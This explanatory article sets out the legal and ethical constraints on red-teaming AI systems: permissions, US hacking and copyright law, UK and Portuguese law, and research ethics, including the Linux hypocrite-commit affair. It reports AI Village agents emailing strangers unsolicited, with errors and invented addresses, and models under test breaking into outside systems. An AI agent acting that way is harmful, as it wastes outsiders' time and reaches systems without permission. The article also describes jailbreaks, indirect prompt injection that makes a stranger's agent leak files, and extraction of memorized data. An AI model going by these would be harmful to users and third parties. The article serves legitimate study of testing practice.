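# Ethical and legal constraints on adversarial testing of AI systems

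## What adversarial testing is and whose permission it needs

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find and fix its weaknesses. A tester may try to get a chatbot to produce forbidden content such as weapon instructions, reveal private data, or take a harmful action such as making a fraudulent payment. The tester then reports what worked to someone who can fix the problem. The practice raises legal and ethical problems because testers deliberately try to cause failures that others are trying to prevent.

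The term "red teaming" comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". It reached AI by way of computer security, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In computer security, a red team has authorization, meaning permission from someone legally entitled to give it, to attack an organization's systems as a real intruder would. AI researchers use the term more loosely, so calling a test red teaming doesn't establish that anyone authorized it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses it for tests of released systems by outside researchers, with or without anyone's explicit consent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a narrower working definition, covering tests that typically take place in a controlled setting with the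 developer's collaboration.

### How a test runs, and who runs it

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, breaks the work into four steps in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024): set up the team and its objectives, write attack prompts and run them on the model, analyze which ones produced harmful output, and act on the findings. Its example is a social media platform that wants to add a chatbot that children will probably use. The testers study past incidents, write prompts meant to elicit pornography, and might find that deliberate misspellings get past the filters. The platform then strengthens its safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that limit what a released model will do. Unlike a benchmark, which gives every model the same prompts, a red team changes its attacks as it learns.

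People can do adversarial testing by hand or automate much of it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the usual automated arrangement, in which one AI model writes the attacks, a second judges the results, and a third is the target.

Developers, which train models, and deployers, which build products on models often trained by someone else, commonly test their own systems in-house. Either can also hire a specialist firm or invite selected experts to do the testing. Governments test AI systems too. Ofcom mentions the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests both what models can do and how well companies' safeguards work.

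Other testers, mostly academics and independent researchers, test public products on their own initiative and start without anyone's permission. Longpre and colleagues credit them with finding model weaknesses in less widely spoken languages, and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the developer's own customization service. Many of them do good-faith research, meaning testing to improve safety or security in a way designed to avoid harm. Their independence is a large part of their value, since a company that picks its own examiners has a conflict of interest.

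### What differs from ordinary security testing

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming is a specialized branch of computer security and should adopt its practices. They point out that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the ordinary software around it. Some researchers disagree and want separate institutions for AI flaws. Either way, some peculiarities of AI systems make permission harder to get right.

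In an ordinary security test, the tester can often prove a flaw harmlessly by getting into a server, taking a screenshot and leaving. When the test is of an AI model, the output that proves the flaw can itself be harmful. For example, a tester who shows that a model will write a working recipe for a nerve agent now has the recipe. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to bring in chemists or virologists when they assess weapons risks.

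Results also vary from run to run because models usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may work on the next attempt. If an attack succeeds one time in a hundred on average, a tester who tries it a hundred times still has about a 37% chance of never seeing it work. This is one reason for CSET's warning that a red team can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Because of this variation, whoever approves a test may be approving thousands of attempts without knowing what they will produce.

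Testing an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as running code or sending messages, can also affect outsiders, meaning people or organizations that never agreed to the test. Jailbreaking a chatbot (talking it out of its safeguards) produces only text, according to a July 2026 article on the legal news site Mondaq. An agent has tools and standing access to accounts, so after a successful attack it may act before a human has looked.

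Some flaws in AI systems have no known fix. Programmers can often fix a security hole with a small change to the code, but Sinha and colleagues say researchers have spent over a decade on one family of attacks against image classifiers and made little progress. This complicates coordinated disclosure, the custom of telling those who can fix a flaw first and the public later, on an agreed schedule. Sinha and colleagues suggest setting longer schedules and involving more parties. They add that computer security also has unfixable flaws, so the difference is one of degree.

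Security testers arrange permission before a test begins, in a stage they call pre-engagement. Sinha and colleagues used an earlier review of 69 papers on security red teams and 99 on AI red teams to chart which stages of a test the papers covered. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a paper can omit a step the researchers took, and a researcher who attacks a model on her own computer may have few people to ask. Still, it suggests that AI researchers adopted the term "red teaming" faster than the practice of formally arranging permission before testing.

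### One bank, six permissions

Suppose a bank has an AI customer-service agent. Customers type into a chat window, and the agent looks up their accounts, disputes charges with merchants and sends emails. The agent runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, which the bank accesses through Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The bank hires an outside firm to attack the agent. The firm may need permission from the bank, Anthropic, AWS, its own testers, the people whose data or likeness the test uses, and anyone the agent might contact.

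The most obvious permission the firm needs is the bank's. As deployer, the bank is a system owner, meaning that it controls a system under test and can permit testing of it. Their agreement should set rules of engagement, which cover when to stop, what happens to the results, and the scope of the test. The scope lists the systems and accounts the test may touch and the methods it may use. No cloud company will give this permission on the bank's behalf. Microsoft, in documentation for the China edition of its Azure cloud, requires outside testers to hold explicit written authorization from the resource owner and says that Azure does not grant it for the customer.

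The bank also cannot give permission on behalf of the companies it relies on. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a guide by experienced security testers, says in its *Pre-engagement Interactions* that clients "do not speak for their third party providers". It tells testers to check that the client owns each target, since a machine they break into could belong to a hospital or a government agency.

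Anthropic, the developer, also has a say, which the bank could easily overlook. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of late November 2026, covers both customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider and end users of products that include Claude. It therefore covers a tester who types into the bank's chat window, even if she has never dealt with Anthropic. Anthropic forbids users to jailbreak its models "without prior authorization from Anthropic". It allows security research that the system owner has authorized, but that exception appears in a different section, on breaking into computers and networks. On a plain reading, the bank's authorization covers an attack on its own servers but not jailbreaking Claude.

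Permission would be less clear if the model were OpenAI's. *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but does not specify whether a request from the bank, rather than from OpenAI, is enough. OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, and each applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions, so an approval in the bank's name might not cover the firm it hires.

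The cloud host also has an interest in the testing, because many organizations' data can sit on the same hardware, but its permission is often easy to get. AWS lets customers test their own infrastructure without prior approval for the services listed on its *Vulnerability Reporting* page, so the bank has to check the list. Microsoft goes further in its security testing rules and encourages attempts to get past an AI system's restrictions, as long as testers stay within accounts and systems they own or have explicit authorization to test. Microsoft may still interrupt a valid test, and the customer's terms of purchase still apply.

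The host may also keep a copy. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, AWS retains all traffic to two Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. If the bank's agent runs on either model, the retained traffic will include anything the testers extract from it, including any real customers' details.

The testers themselves must agree to the work. Ofcom warns that it can expose people to upsetting material and damage their wellbeing, and a manager's signature on the contract does not mean that employees are willing to read abuse. PTES also cautions testers not to assume that their firm will take responsibility if they break the law, and tells them to check the law in each place where they test.

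If a tester persuades the agent to read out a real customer's balance, that customer loses some privacy, and neither the bank nor Anthropic asked for her consent. Microsoft requires testers who accidentally access such data to stop immediately, report it, delete the data and share none of it. A tester might also want to imitate a real customer's voice to test whether this deceives the agent, but the bank can't consent on the customer's behalf. OpenAI forbids using a person's image or voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Invented customers with invented accounts avoid most of these problems but make the test somewhat less realistic.

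The last group is the people the agent might contact, such as a merchant who receives a false dispute or a customer who gets an alarming email about her savings. Microsoft bars testers from using its services to phish or otherwise deceive others, and Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Testers cannot get these people's consent in advance because the agent has not yet chosen whom to contact. The practical solution is to prevent the agent from reaching them, for instance by using a mail server that delivers nothing.

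A contract can settle who gathers the permissions. The testing firm NCC Group's *Example authorisation form* makes the client responsible for getting any consent that third-party hosts require. Such a clause does not replace consent that a host never gave, so a tester who relies on the client's word still runs the risk that PTES describes.

US courts have not settled how far one party's permission can substitute for another's. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent that entered Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. In August 2026 an appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity, reasoning that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) that the ruling left contract claims open. Another firm, ZwillGen,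 points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization.

### Illegal, in breach of contract, or only wrong

The consequences of testing without permission depend on the kind of rule that requires it. Authorization is usually decisive for hacking offenses, which is why security testers care about getting signed permission. Other offenses apply even when everyone involved consents. UK law makes it a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so a company that directly tested whether its image generator would produce any would risk prosecution, as Ofcom wrote in July 2024. Such a test would be a crime even if the bank, the developer and the cloud host all agreed to it.

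A researcher who jailbreaks a public chatbot at home and harms nobody may have committed no crime, but she has probably broken a contract. Anthropic tells users that its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) "are a contract" that includes the usage policy, and OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations". A company can sue over a breach or simply close the account. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers doing good-faith work had lost their accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. OpenAI now lets users appeal if they think it has enforced its policies wrongly.

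Some conduct is wrong even where no law or contract clearly forbids it. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents in AI Village, an open-ended experiment by the non-profit Sage, had the goal of doing random acts of kindness. One of them, running on Claude Opus 4.5, found the programmer Rob Pike's email address in a public code record and sent him an effusive thank-you note. Pike was furious. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the experiment's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. He also noted that in November the organizers had described about 300 emails from their agents to charities and game journalists, most of them with factual errors and many to addresses the agents had made up.

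Sage was not trying to break anything, and sending a thank-you note violates no obvious law. Willison complained that the experiment wasted the time of people who had nothing to do with it, and that no human reviewed the emails before they went out. Some onlookers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the wasted time was probably minimal. He added that the team had now told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email and probably should have done so sooner.

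## Hacking and copyright law applied to attacks on models, from 2020

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, whether using a computer is a crime depends on whether the use was authorized. Congress passed the law in 1984 and never defined "without authorization". Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, lists seven federal cases in which guilt depended on a dispute over authorization. The phrase is even harder to apply to attacks on AI models, because a person who jailbreaks a chatbot usually has an account and types the attack into the same box the company invited her to use.

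In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues asked which attacks on a commercial machine-learning system would break this law. The team, which included the security expert Bruce Schneier and the Harvard lawyer Kendra Albert, focused on two offenses.

The access offense makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information. Courts apply it to practically any computer connected to the internet. The damage offense makes it a crime to knowingly send a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorization. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

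Researchers who violate the statute can face heavy penalties. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's document site, a first access offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for commercial gain, furthered another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth over $5,000. A first damage offense can carry ten years if it causes, for example, $5,000 in losses. Victims can also sue. Two related offenses punish people who access a computer without authorization and then cause damage. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) explains that the one covering reckless damage became important in 2026, when models under test broke into outside companies' systems.

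### Two readings of "exceeds authorized access"

In 2020 the federal appeals courts disagreed about when someone with permission to use a computer exceeds authorized access. Courts covering Illinois, Massachusetts and Texas, among other states, held that a user does so by getting information for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching a policy or terms of service. Courts covering New York and California held that the user also had to get around a technical barrier to reach off-limits information. Siva Kumar and colleagues call these the broad and narrow interpretations.

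The comparison uses a hypothetical paid image-recognition service. The attacker is a legitimate customer who initially knows nothing about the model's training data or algorithm. The terms of service, based on Google's, forbid customers to reverse-engineer the service, disrupt it, build databases from its output, make derivative works or misrepresent ownership.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Access offense, narrow reading | Access offense, broad reading | Damage offense |
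|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | No | No | No |
| Model inversion | Infers private features of the training data from answers | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Model stealing | Builds a copy of the model from its answers | No | Possible | No |
| Reprogramming | Makes the model do a task its creator did not intend | No | Yes | Yes |
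| Poisoning | Corrupts data on which the model will train | No | Possible | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model before users download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Software exploit | Attacks ordinary code around the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the narrow reading, a customer who only sends queries does not commit the access offense, however clever the queries are. This holds even for model stealing. Researchers had copied models hosted by Microsoft, IBM, Google and others to over 80% accuracy for less than $3, but they did not bypass any barrier. They drew inferences from answers they were entitled to receive. Supply-chain attacks and software exploits are offenses under both readings because they are ordinary hacking that involves an AI system.

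The broad reading makes criminal liability depend on the company's terms. Evasion is the attack most similar to today's jailbreaks, and it is marked "no" in the broad-reading column only because the hypothetical terms did not forbid tricking the model. Anthropic and OpenAI now forbid users to bypass their safeguards, so the same reasoning would probably produce a "yes" today.

The verdict on reprogramming is the least convincing of the eight. Siva Kumar and colleagues reasoned that queries that make an image classifier count squares impair the system's integrity and so cause damage, but the model works just as well for other customers. Three of the team later suggested, more cautiously, that repurposing a model could count as damage where it also affects other users.

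### What *Van Buren* changed

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and thought this would improve security. They argued that terms of service deter researchers but not criminals, and that companies that could no longer rely on those terms would have to build better technical defenses.

In *Van Buren v. United States*, a police officer had searched a police database, which he was allowed to use for his work, in order to sell what he found. The buyer was part of an FBI sting. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for the officer by six votes to three, according to its docket, *No. 19-783*. The Court held that a person exceeds authorized access when he enters a computer with permission and then obtains information from areas that are off-limits to him, such as files, folders or databases. Justice Amy Coney Barrett described this as "a gates-up-or-down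 inquiry", in a passage quoted by Project DISCO, a technology policy blog. The officer had permission to access the database, so his motive for searching it did not matter.

The ruling removes most of what the broad reading added to the table. A customer who copies a model through its answers no longer commits the access offense merely by having a forbidden purpose. The damage offense does not depend on access, so the ruling does not affect it, and poisoning a model remains legally risky.

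But the Court did not settle what counts as a gate. Kerr had urged the justices to require a technical barrier, but Barrett did not take up the point, according to the ABA Journal article *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. A footnote left open whether a contract or policy could close a gate. The digital-rights group EFF found the footnote odd because most of the opinion seems to point toward technical limits. A company could still argue that its terms put some part of its system entirely off-limits.

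### The Justice Department's promise to researchers

The Justice Department largely resolved that uncertainty for its own prosecutors in May 2022. Its charging policy, *9-48.000*, allows them to bring an "exceeds authorized access" case only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the defendant knowingly entered one that was closed to them. Violating a public website's terms of service is not enough. When the department announced the policy, its examples included embellishing a dating profile and creating fictional accounts on a hiring website.

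The policy also directs prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. They must also use the results primarily to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner, even if they call it research.

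This protection has serious limits. The policy is guidance for government lawyers, a defendant cannot enforce it in court, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also doesn't affect civil suits, which is why researchers have also asked companies to promise not to sue. A victim of a CFAA violation can sue if, for example, the violation caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year, including the reasonable costs of investigating and responding. A company that hires consultants to investigate an intrusion could reach that amount in a few days. It would still have to prove the violation, and *Van Buren* indicated that the losses must result from technological harm.

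Researchers can also lose permission partway through a project. If a company sends a clear cease-and-desist letter, the department treats any later access as unauthorized. A researcher who keeps going can no longer say that she only broke the terms of service, though she may still qualify for the good-faith exception.

The definition of good faith covers only work on security. HackerOne (2024), which runs programs for reporting security flaws, pointed out that this creates a potential gap for people who test AI systems for bias, toxic content or misinformation. For example, the definition may not cover someone who sends a hiring model a thousand invented résumés to see whether it scores women lower, because that person is not looking for a security flaw.

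She may need the exception less than she fears. If she uses her own account and breaches only the terms of service, prosecutors following the policy will not charge her with exceeding authorized access, whatever she was testing for. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal trial court similarly found that academics who planned to break consumer websites' terms for their research would not commit a crime under the CFAA. The difference between security and bias research matters when a test goes past a technical barrier, for instance into an unreleased version of the hiring model. A security researcher who did that could at least invoke the policy, while a bias researcher could not be sure that it applied.

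### Is a language model one area or several?

Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote their analysis before ChatGPT existed. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar examined prompt injection, which they define broadly as input that makes a language model behave in ways its designer did not intend, including jailbreaks. They conclude that "a reasonable case can be made" that such attacks violate the CFAA, even when the attacker is a security researcher acting in good faith. They also think courts could read the law more narrowly.

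Their easiest case is a tester with no permission to use the system, such as one who gets past a login screen. She has accessed a computer without authorization, and good intentions are no defense because the offense requires only that she meant to get in. The hard cases involve people who already have accounts, whose liability depends on whether a language model has separate "areas" in the *Van Buren* sense. The box where users type might be one area, and the developer's hidden instructions and the underlying model might be others.

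Albert and colleagues find support for two answers in the opinion. Some passages treat exceeding access as entering a forbidden area. On that view, a person who types into a box she is allowed to use has not entered one. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret. Other passages require only that the person obtain information located in an off-limits area, which she could do using only the box. The consequences of choosing one view over the other vary widely between tests.

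### A jailbreak typed into a public chatbot

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024), a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues that a researcher with an ordinary account who talks a public chatbot into writing bomb instructions has committed unauthorized access. He reasons that the company's code determines which content is permissible and that the researcher deliberately got around it. In his view, the instructions count as information she obtained, whether the model had stored them or generated them on the spot. He likens the attack to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a website's form and gets back records they should not see. Kerr considers SQL injection illegal.

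The analogy fails because the database records existed behind a barrier before the attack, while the chatbot composed the bomb instructions in response to the attacker's request. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) makes the related objection that a jailbreaker spoofs no password and bypasses no actual code restriction, but asks a question that the model will answer even though its creator would rather it didn't. The paper extends this point to people who download a model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, since the provider has already given them the entire model.

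Kerr distinguishes a "real barrier" from a "speed bump", and Kilovaty admits that it is hard to tell which an AI company's restrictions are. He suggests that courts might look instead at the user's intent and at how dangerous the output is. These may be sensible tests for a new law, but the existing offense depends on whether someone was entitled to obtain the information, which has little to do with how dangerous the information is.

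His argument is stronger when a separate program screens prompts before they reach the model, because such a filter at least resembles a gate. It is weaker when the refusal comes from the model's own training, because the refusal and the answer then come from the same model. On balance, a plain jailbreak by an account holder is probably not a federal hacking crime. The damage offense does not fit either, because courts have generally held that merely disclosing information does no "damage" to a computer.

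Companies may still describe adversarial prompting as hacking. In early 2024, OpenAI told a federal court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that violated its terms of use. OpenAI was defending itself against a copyright suit and did not bring a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but the word could reasonably alarm a researcher with no legal department.

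Fraud law is another, more remote concern. Many jailbreaks involve lying to the model about who is asking or why, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) lists probing a model's guardrails with false information as research that might raise fraud concerns. Federal fraud offenses generally require a scheme to get money or property, so a tester who only wants to see what the model will write is unlikely to be prosecuted.

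### A hidden instruction planted for someone else's agent

In an indirect prompt injection, a researcher might hide an instruction in a web page that makes a stranger's AI agent email her the stranger's files. This does far more harm than a typical jailbreak, but the access offense fits it awkwardly. Albert and colleagues note that the stranger, not the researcher, sent the agent to the page, and that the stranger never intended to access anything forbidden. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* (2026) that the law has a gap here, because the attacker only writes on her own page and the agent passes every access check with valid credentials.

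The August 2026 appeals ruling in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity gives this view some support, because the judges treated the customer as the one who accessed Amazon's computers through the shopping agent. But that customer wanted the agent to shop, whereas the stranger here never asked his agent to give away his files.

The gap is probably smaller than Khanna suggests. Section 2 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. If the researcher had logged in to the stranger's account and taken the files, she would plainly have committed the access offense. Albert and colleagues discuss a similar theory for poisoned training data, in which an innocent party becomes the attacker's tool. They call the theory novel and are unsure whether a court would accept it.

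If the hidden instruction tells the agent to delete files, the damage offense is the more natural charge. A prosecutor would have to show that an English sentence on a web page counts as a "program, information, code, or command", and that the researcher caused its transmission. Albert and colleagues found little case law on this. The nearest precedent they cite involved MIT students who planned a conference talk on riding Boston's subway for free. The transit authority argued that the talk would be a harmful transmission. At a 2008 hearing the judge favored a narrower, more technical reading, but the parties settled before he issued an opinion.

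That leaves room for a free-speech defense, especially for prompts in plain English. But courts allow tighter restrictions on language that performs a function, as computer code does, and an instruction written for an agent to carry out closely resembles code. A researcher can avoid the problem by planting the instruction where only her own agent, working with invented accounts, will find it.

### Extracting stored personal data

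Personal data can leak from the training data a model has memorized or from a database connected to the model. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to disclose some of its memorized data, including real people's contact details, by asking it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. Whether they committed the access offense depends on which view of *Van Buren* a court adopts. If exceeding access means entering a forbidden area, they did not, because they used only the input box. If obtaining off-limits information is enough, they may have, provided the court regards the underlying model as a separate area.

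Testing a model connected to a database carries more legal risk. If a tester gets a bank's agent to read out another customer's balance, the information comes from an account the tester had no right to open. Under the Justice Department's policy, prosecutors may bring a case against, for example, someone who goes from her own account on a shared service into another person's. The barrier between accounts need not be strong. The department notes that weak defenses often let intruders in, and that even a failed attempt to keep people out can show that the defendant knew she was unwelcome. A bank that gave its agent access to every account, with only a written instruction to be discreet, might have trouble proving that it had a barrier at all. Because of this uncertainty, the bank's signed authorization matters more for this test than for any other.

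The statute also makes it an offense to cause damage and loss through unauthorized access. Both are required, so a leak that impairs nothing does not qualify. Albert and colleagues misstate the requirement as "damage or loss" and suggest that a company's cleanup costs alone could support this charge. Those costs matter more in a civil suit based on the access offense, where a victim can rely on either damage or loss.

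### The copyright exemption that researchers sought in 2024

Copyright law is relevant because software is a copyrighted work. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it illegal to circumvent technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. The ban applies even to research, as HackerOne explains in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. Every three years the Copyright Office considers petitions for temporary exemptions, and security researchers won one in 2015. Under the standard in the Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, petitioners must show that the ban is hindering, or is likely to hinder, lawful uses of a class of works.

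In the 2024 round, AI researchers sought an exemption for testing whether AI systems are trustworthy, including whether they produce discriminatory, sexually explicit or infringing output. The Justice Department wrote in favor of legal protection for AI research, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these rulemakings, backed an exemption modeled on the one for security. But Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress refused it in October.

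Perlmutter's reason was that the petitioners' troubles came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. For example, an exemption from section 1201 would not make a company restore the account of a researcher it had suspended for jailbreaking. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. Suzy Wilson, another Copyright Office official, stressed that the decision was not a judgment on the value of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

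The Copyright Office's refusal to grant an exemption was less harmful to researchers than it seemed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in an analysis sympathetic to the researchers, identifies three methods that the Office does not regard as circumvention: using jailbreak prompts or prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user may send requests. Testers who use only these methods probably need no exemption. Breaking encryption or copy protection for tests unrelated to security probably remains illegal. The Office's view does not bind the courts, but it would help a researcher threatened with a suit under section 1201.

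It offers no protection under the CFAA, which can treat the same act differently from section 1201. Opening a new account after a ban may be lawful under section 1201, but it could be unauthorized access under the Justice Department's policy if the ban came with a clear written order to stay away.

The 2024 refusal still stood in December 2026. Exemptions change only at the end of a rulemaking, and the next one is due to finish in October 2027. Researchers can petition again with new evidence, but they would face the same objection unless they identified lawful tests that section 1201 itself prevents.

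### Britain's missing defense, and Portugal's new one

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is harsher as written than the CFAA. Someone commits the basic offense by making a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if she knows that the access is unauthorized. She faces up to two years in prison, even if she obtains no information and never gains access. A further offense, with a maximum of ten years, covers unauthorized acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about whether she will. Access is unauthorized unless the person controls that kind of access herself or has consent from someone who does.

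In a 1999 extradition case, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the act covered an American Express employee who was allowed to access some customers' accounts but accessed others. A tester who got a bank's agent to reveal a stranger's balance without permission would be in a similar position. A jailbreaker's position is less clear, because it depends on whether permission to use a chatbot covers uses that its terms forbid. The act gives neither tester a defense of good faith or public interest, so both rely on prosecutors deciding that a case isn't worth bringing.

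Reform has been slow. The Home Office began a review in 2021 and consulted on changes in 2023. Members of the House of Lords later tried to add a defense for researchers to a data bill, but the government resisted. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, accepted the criticism and said the government was looking at a statutory defense for people who find and report vulnerabilities, if they meet certain safeguards.

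Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025, enacted the same month, added an article to the country's cybercrime law that exempts some unauthorized access from punishment. Researchers must aim only to find vulnerabilities they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them, and they may not profit beyond their normal pay. They must also limit their actions to what is necessary, report promptly to the system owner and the national cybersecurity center, and delete any data obtained within ten days of the fix. The exemption does not cover methods such as denial-of-service attacks, phishing, social engineering and malware.

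Portuguese researchers thus have a defense they can raise in court, which neither the Justice Department's policy nor British law offers. But the drafters had conventional security research in mind. A test for bias would be hard to describe as a search for a security vulnerability, and the ten-day deadline makes sense only if somebody can fix the flaw. Using a hidden instruction to trick a stranger's agent into giving up that person's files also comes close to phishing.

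## Research ethics and the people used in a test, from 2021

A tester can deceive people or waste their time without breaking into any computer, so hacking law does little to protect those people. Universities rely instead on research ethics, which medicine and psychology developed after a series of scandals. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, is the best-known version for computing. It adapts three principles from the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to research on people, and adds a fourth.

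Respect for persons, the first principle, mainly requires informed consent. The researcher explains the project and its risks in plain language, and people can refuse or quit later without penalty. Beneficence requires researchers to minimize harm and weigh any remaining harm against the benefit to society, ignoring any benefit to themselves. Justice requires researchers to choose subjects fairly, so they should not pick a group just because it is easy to reach. The added principle, respect for law and public interest, includes being open about methods and accountable for results.

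Researchers may sometimes deceive their subjects. Someone studying phishing, for example, can't announce which email is fake. Under US rules, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm subjects' rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and researchers debrief subjects where appropriate by telling them the relevant facts afterwards.

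*The Menlo Report* recommends that researchers consider people who are not research subjects, such as a person whose name a tester types into a prompt.

### Why many AI tests never reach a board

US regulations define a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either identifiable private information or data from an interaction or intervention. A red team attacking a model collects data about the model, so it can reasonably conclude that it has no human subjects and never contact a review board. Dittrich and colleagues thought researchers should ask whether their work could harm people, whether or not those people count as subjects.

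Many testers also have no board to consult. The US rules mainly bind federally funded research, so an independent researcher or a company testing its own model with its own money can usually proceed without review.

Ethics review may not help much even when it happens. Dittrich and colleagues warned that boards with little computing expertise might wrongly exempt risky projects. Boards may also never hear about studies that use only public posts. *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, an article on the science news site Retraction Watch, cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of Reddit studies mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Some of the others may have had approval without mentioning it.

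### Flawed patches for Linux

The first major dispute did not involve AI, but it is a useful precedent because the safeguard being tested consisted of people. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Anyone can email a proposed code change, called a patch, and maintainers review it before accepting it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could get a vulnerability past the maintainers.

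Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, describe their method. They first studied 138 patches in which other people had introduced bugs. They then used software to find three places in the kernel where one more condition would create a vulnerability, along with three minor bugs that needed fixing. For each bug, they wrote a fix of fewer than five lines that also supplied the missing condition. In August 2020 they emailed these patches without revealing who they were. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they would immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and send a correct one.

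The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference where the paper had been due to appear, concluded that the experiment did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. In its statement on the affair, IEEE S&P (2021) counted five patches from two anonymous accounts. The researchers had sent one by accident, and another was actually a valid fix, which Linux accepted. Maintainers did not accept the three flawed patches, though not necessarily because of the planted flaws.

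Wu and Lu argued that they were studying a process rather than individuals, that they collected no personal data, and that no flawed code reached any Linux user, but they admitted wasting maintainers' time. They had not asked their ethics board beforehand because they did not think this was human research. They later explained in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had not asked the maintainers for permission because maintainers who knew of the study "would be on the lookout" for flawed patches.

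In a letter to the conference, Linderud, Torres-Arias and colleagues argued that the risk was larger than Wu and Lu acknowledged, because automated systems copy patches into other versions of the software and might copy a flawed one without its correction. This did not happen, but the possibility shows why a promise to point out the flaw in time is a weak safeguard.

One IEEE S&P reviewer briefly raised an ethical concern, but nobody followed it up, and the paper scored in the top 5% of submissions. After Lu tweeted the abstract in November 2020 and drew complaints, the conference asked the authors to consult their university's review board. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper. The conference did not examine the paperwork until 2021, when it found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. The people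 who examined it for the conference still disagreed about whether the maintainers were human subjects, but they had no doubt that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected. They also believed that a simulated software project would have produced evidence at least as good, with much less potential for harm.

The affair became a scandal in April 2021, when the same research group sent Linux new patches from an unrelated project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, took them for another experiment and banned contributions from the whole university. The researchers apologized and withdrew the paper within days. Linux's Technical Advisory Board then had to re-review 435 contributions linked to the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. More than 80 developers helped, TechRadar reported in *More than 80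 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. Wu and Lu had kept their patches short to save maintainers' time, but they had not allowed for losing the maintainers' trust, which left Linux developers feeling they had to check the group's honest work too.

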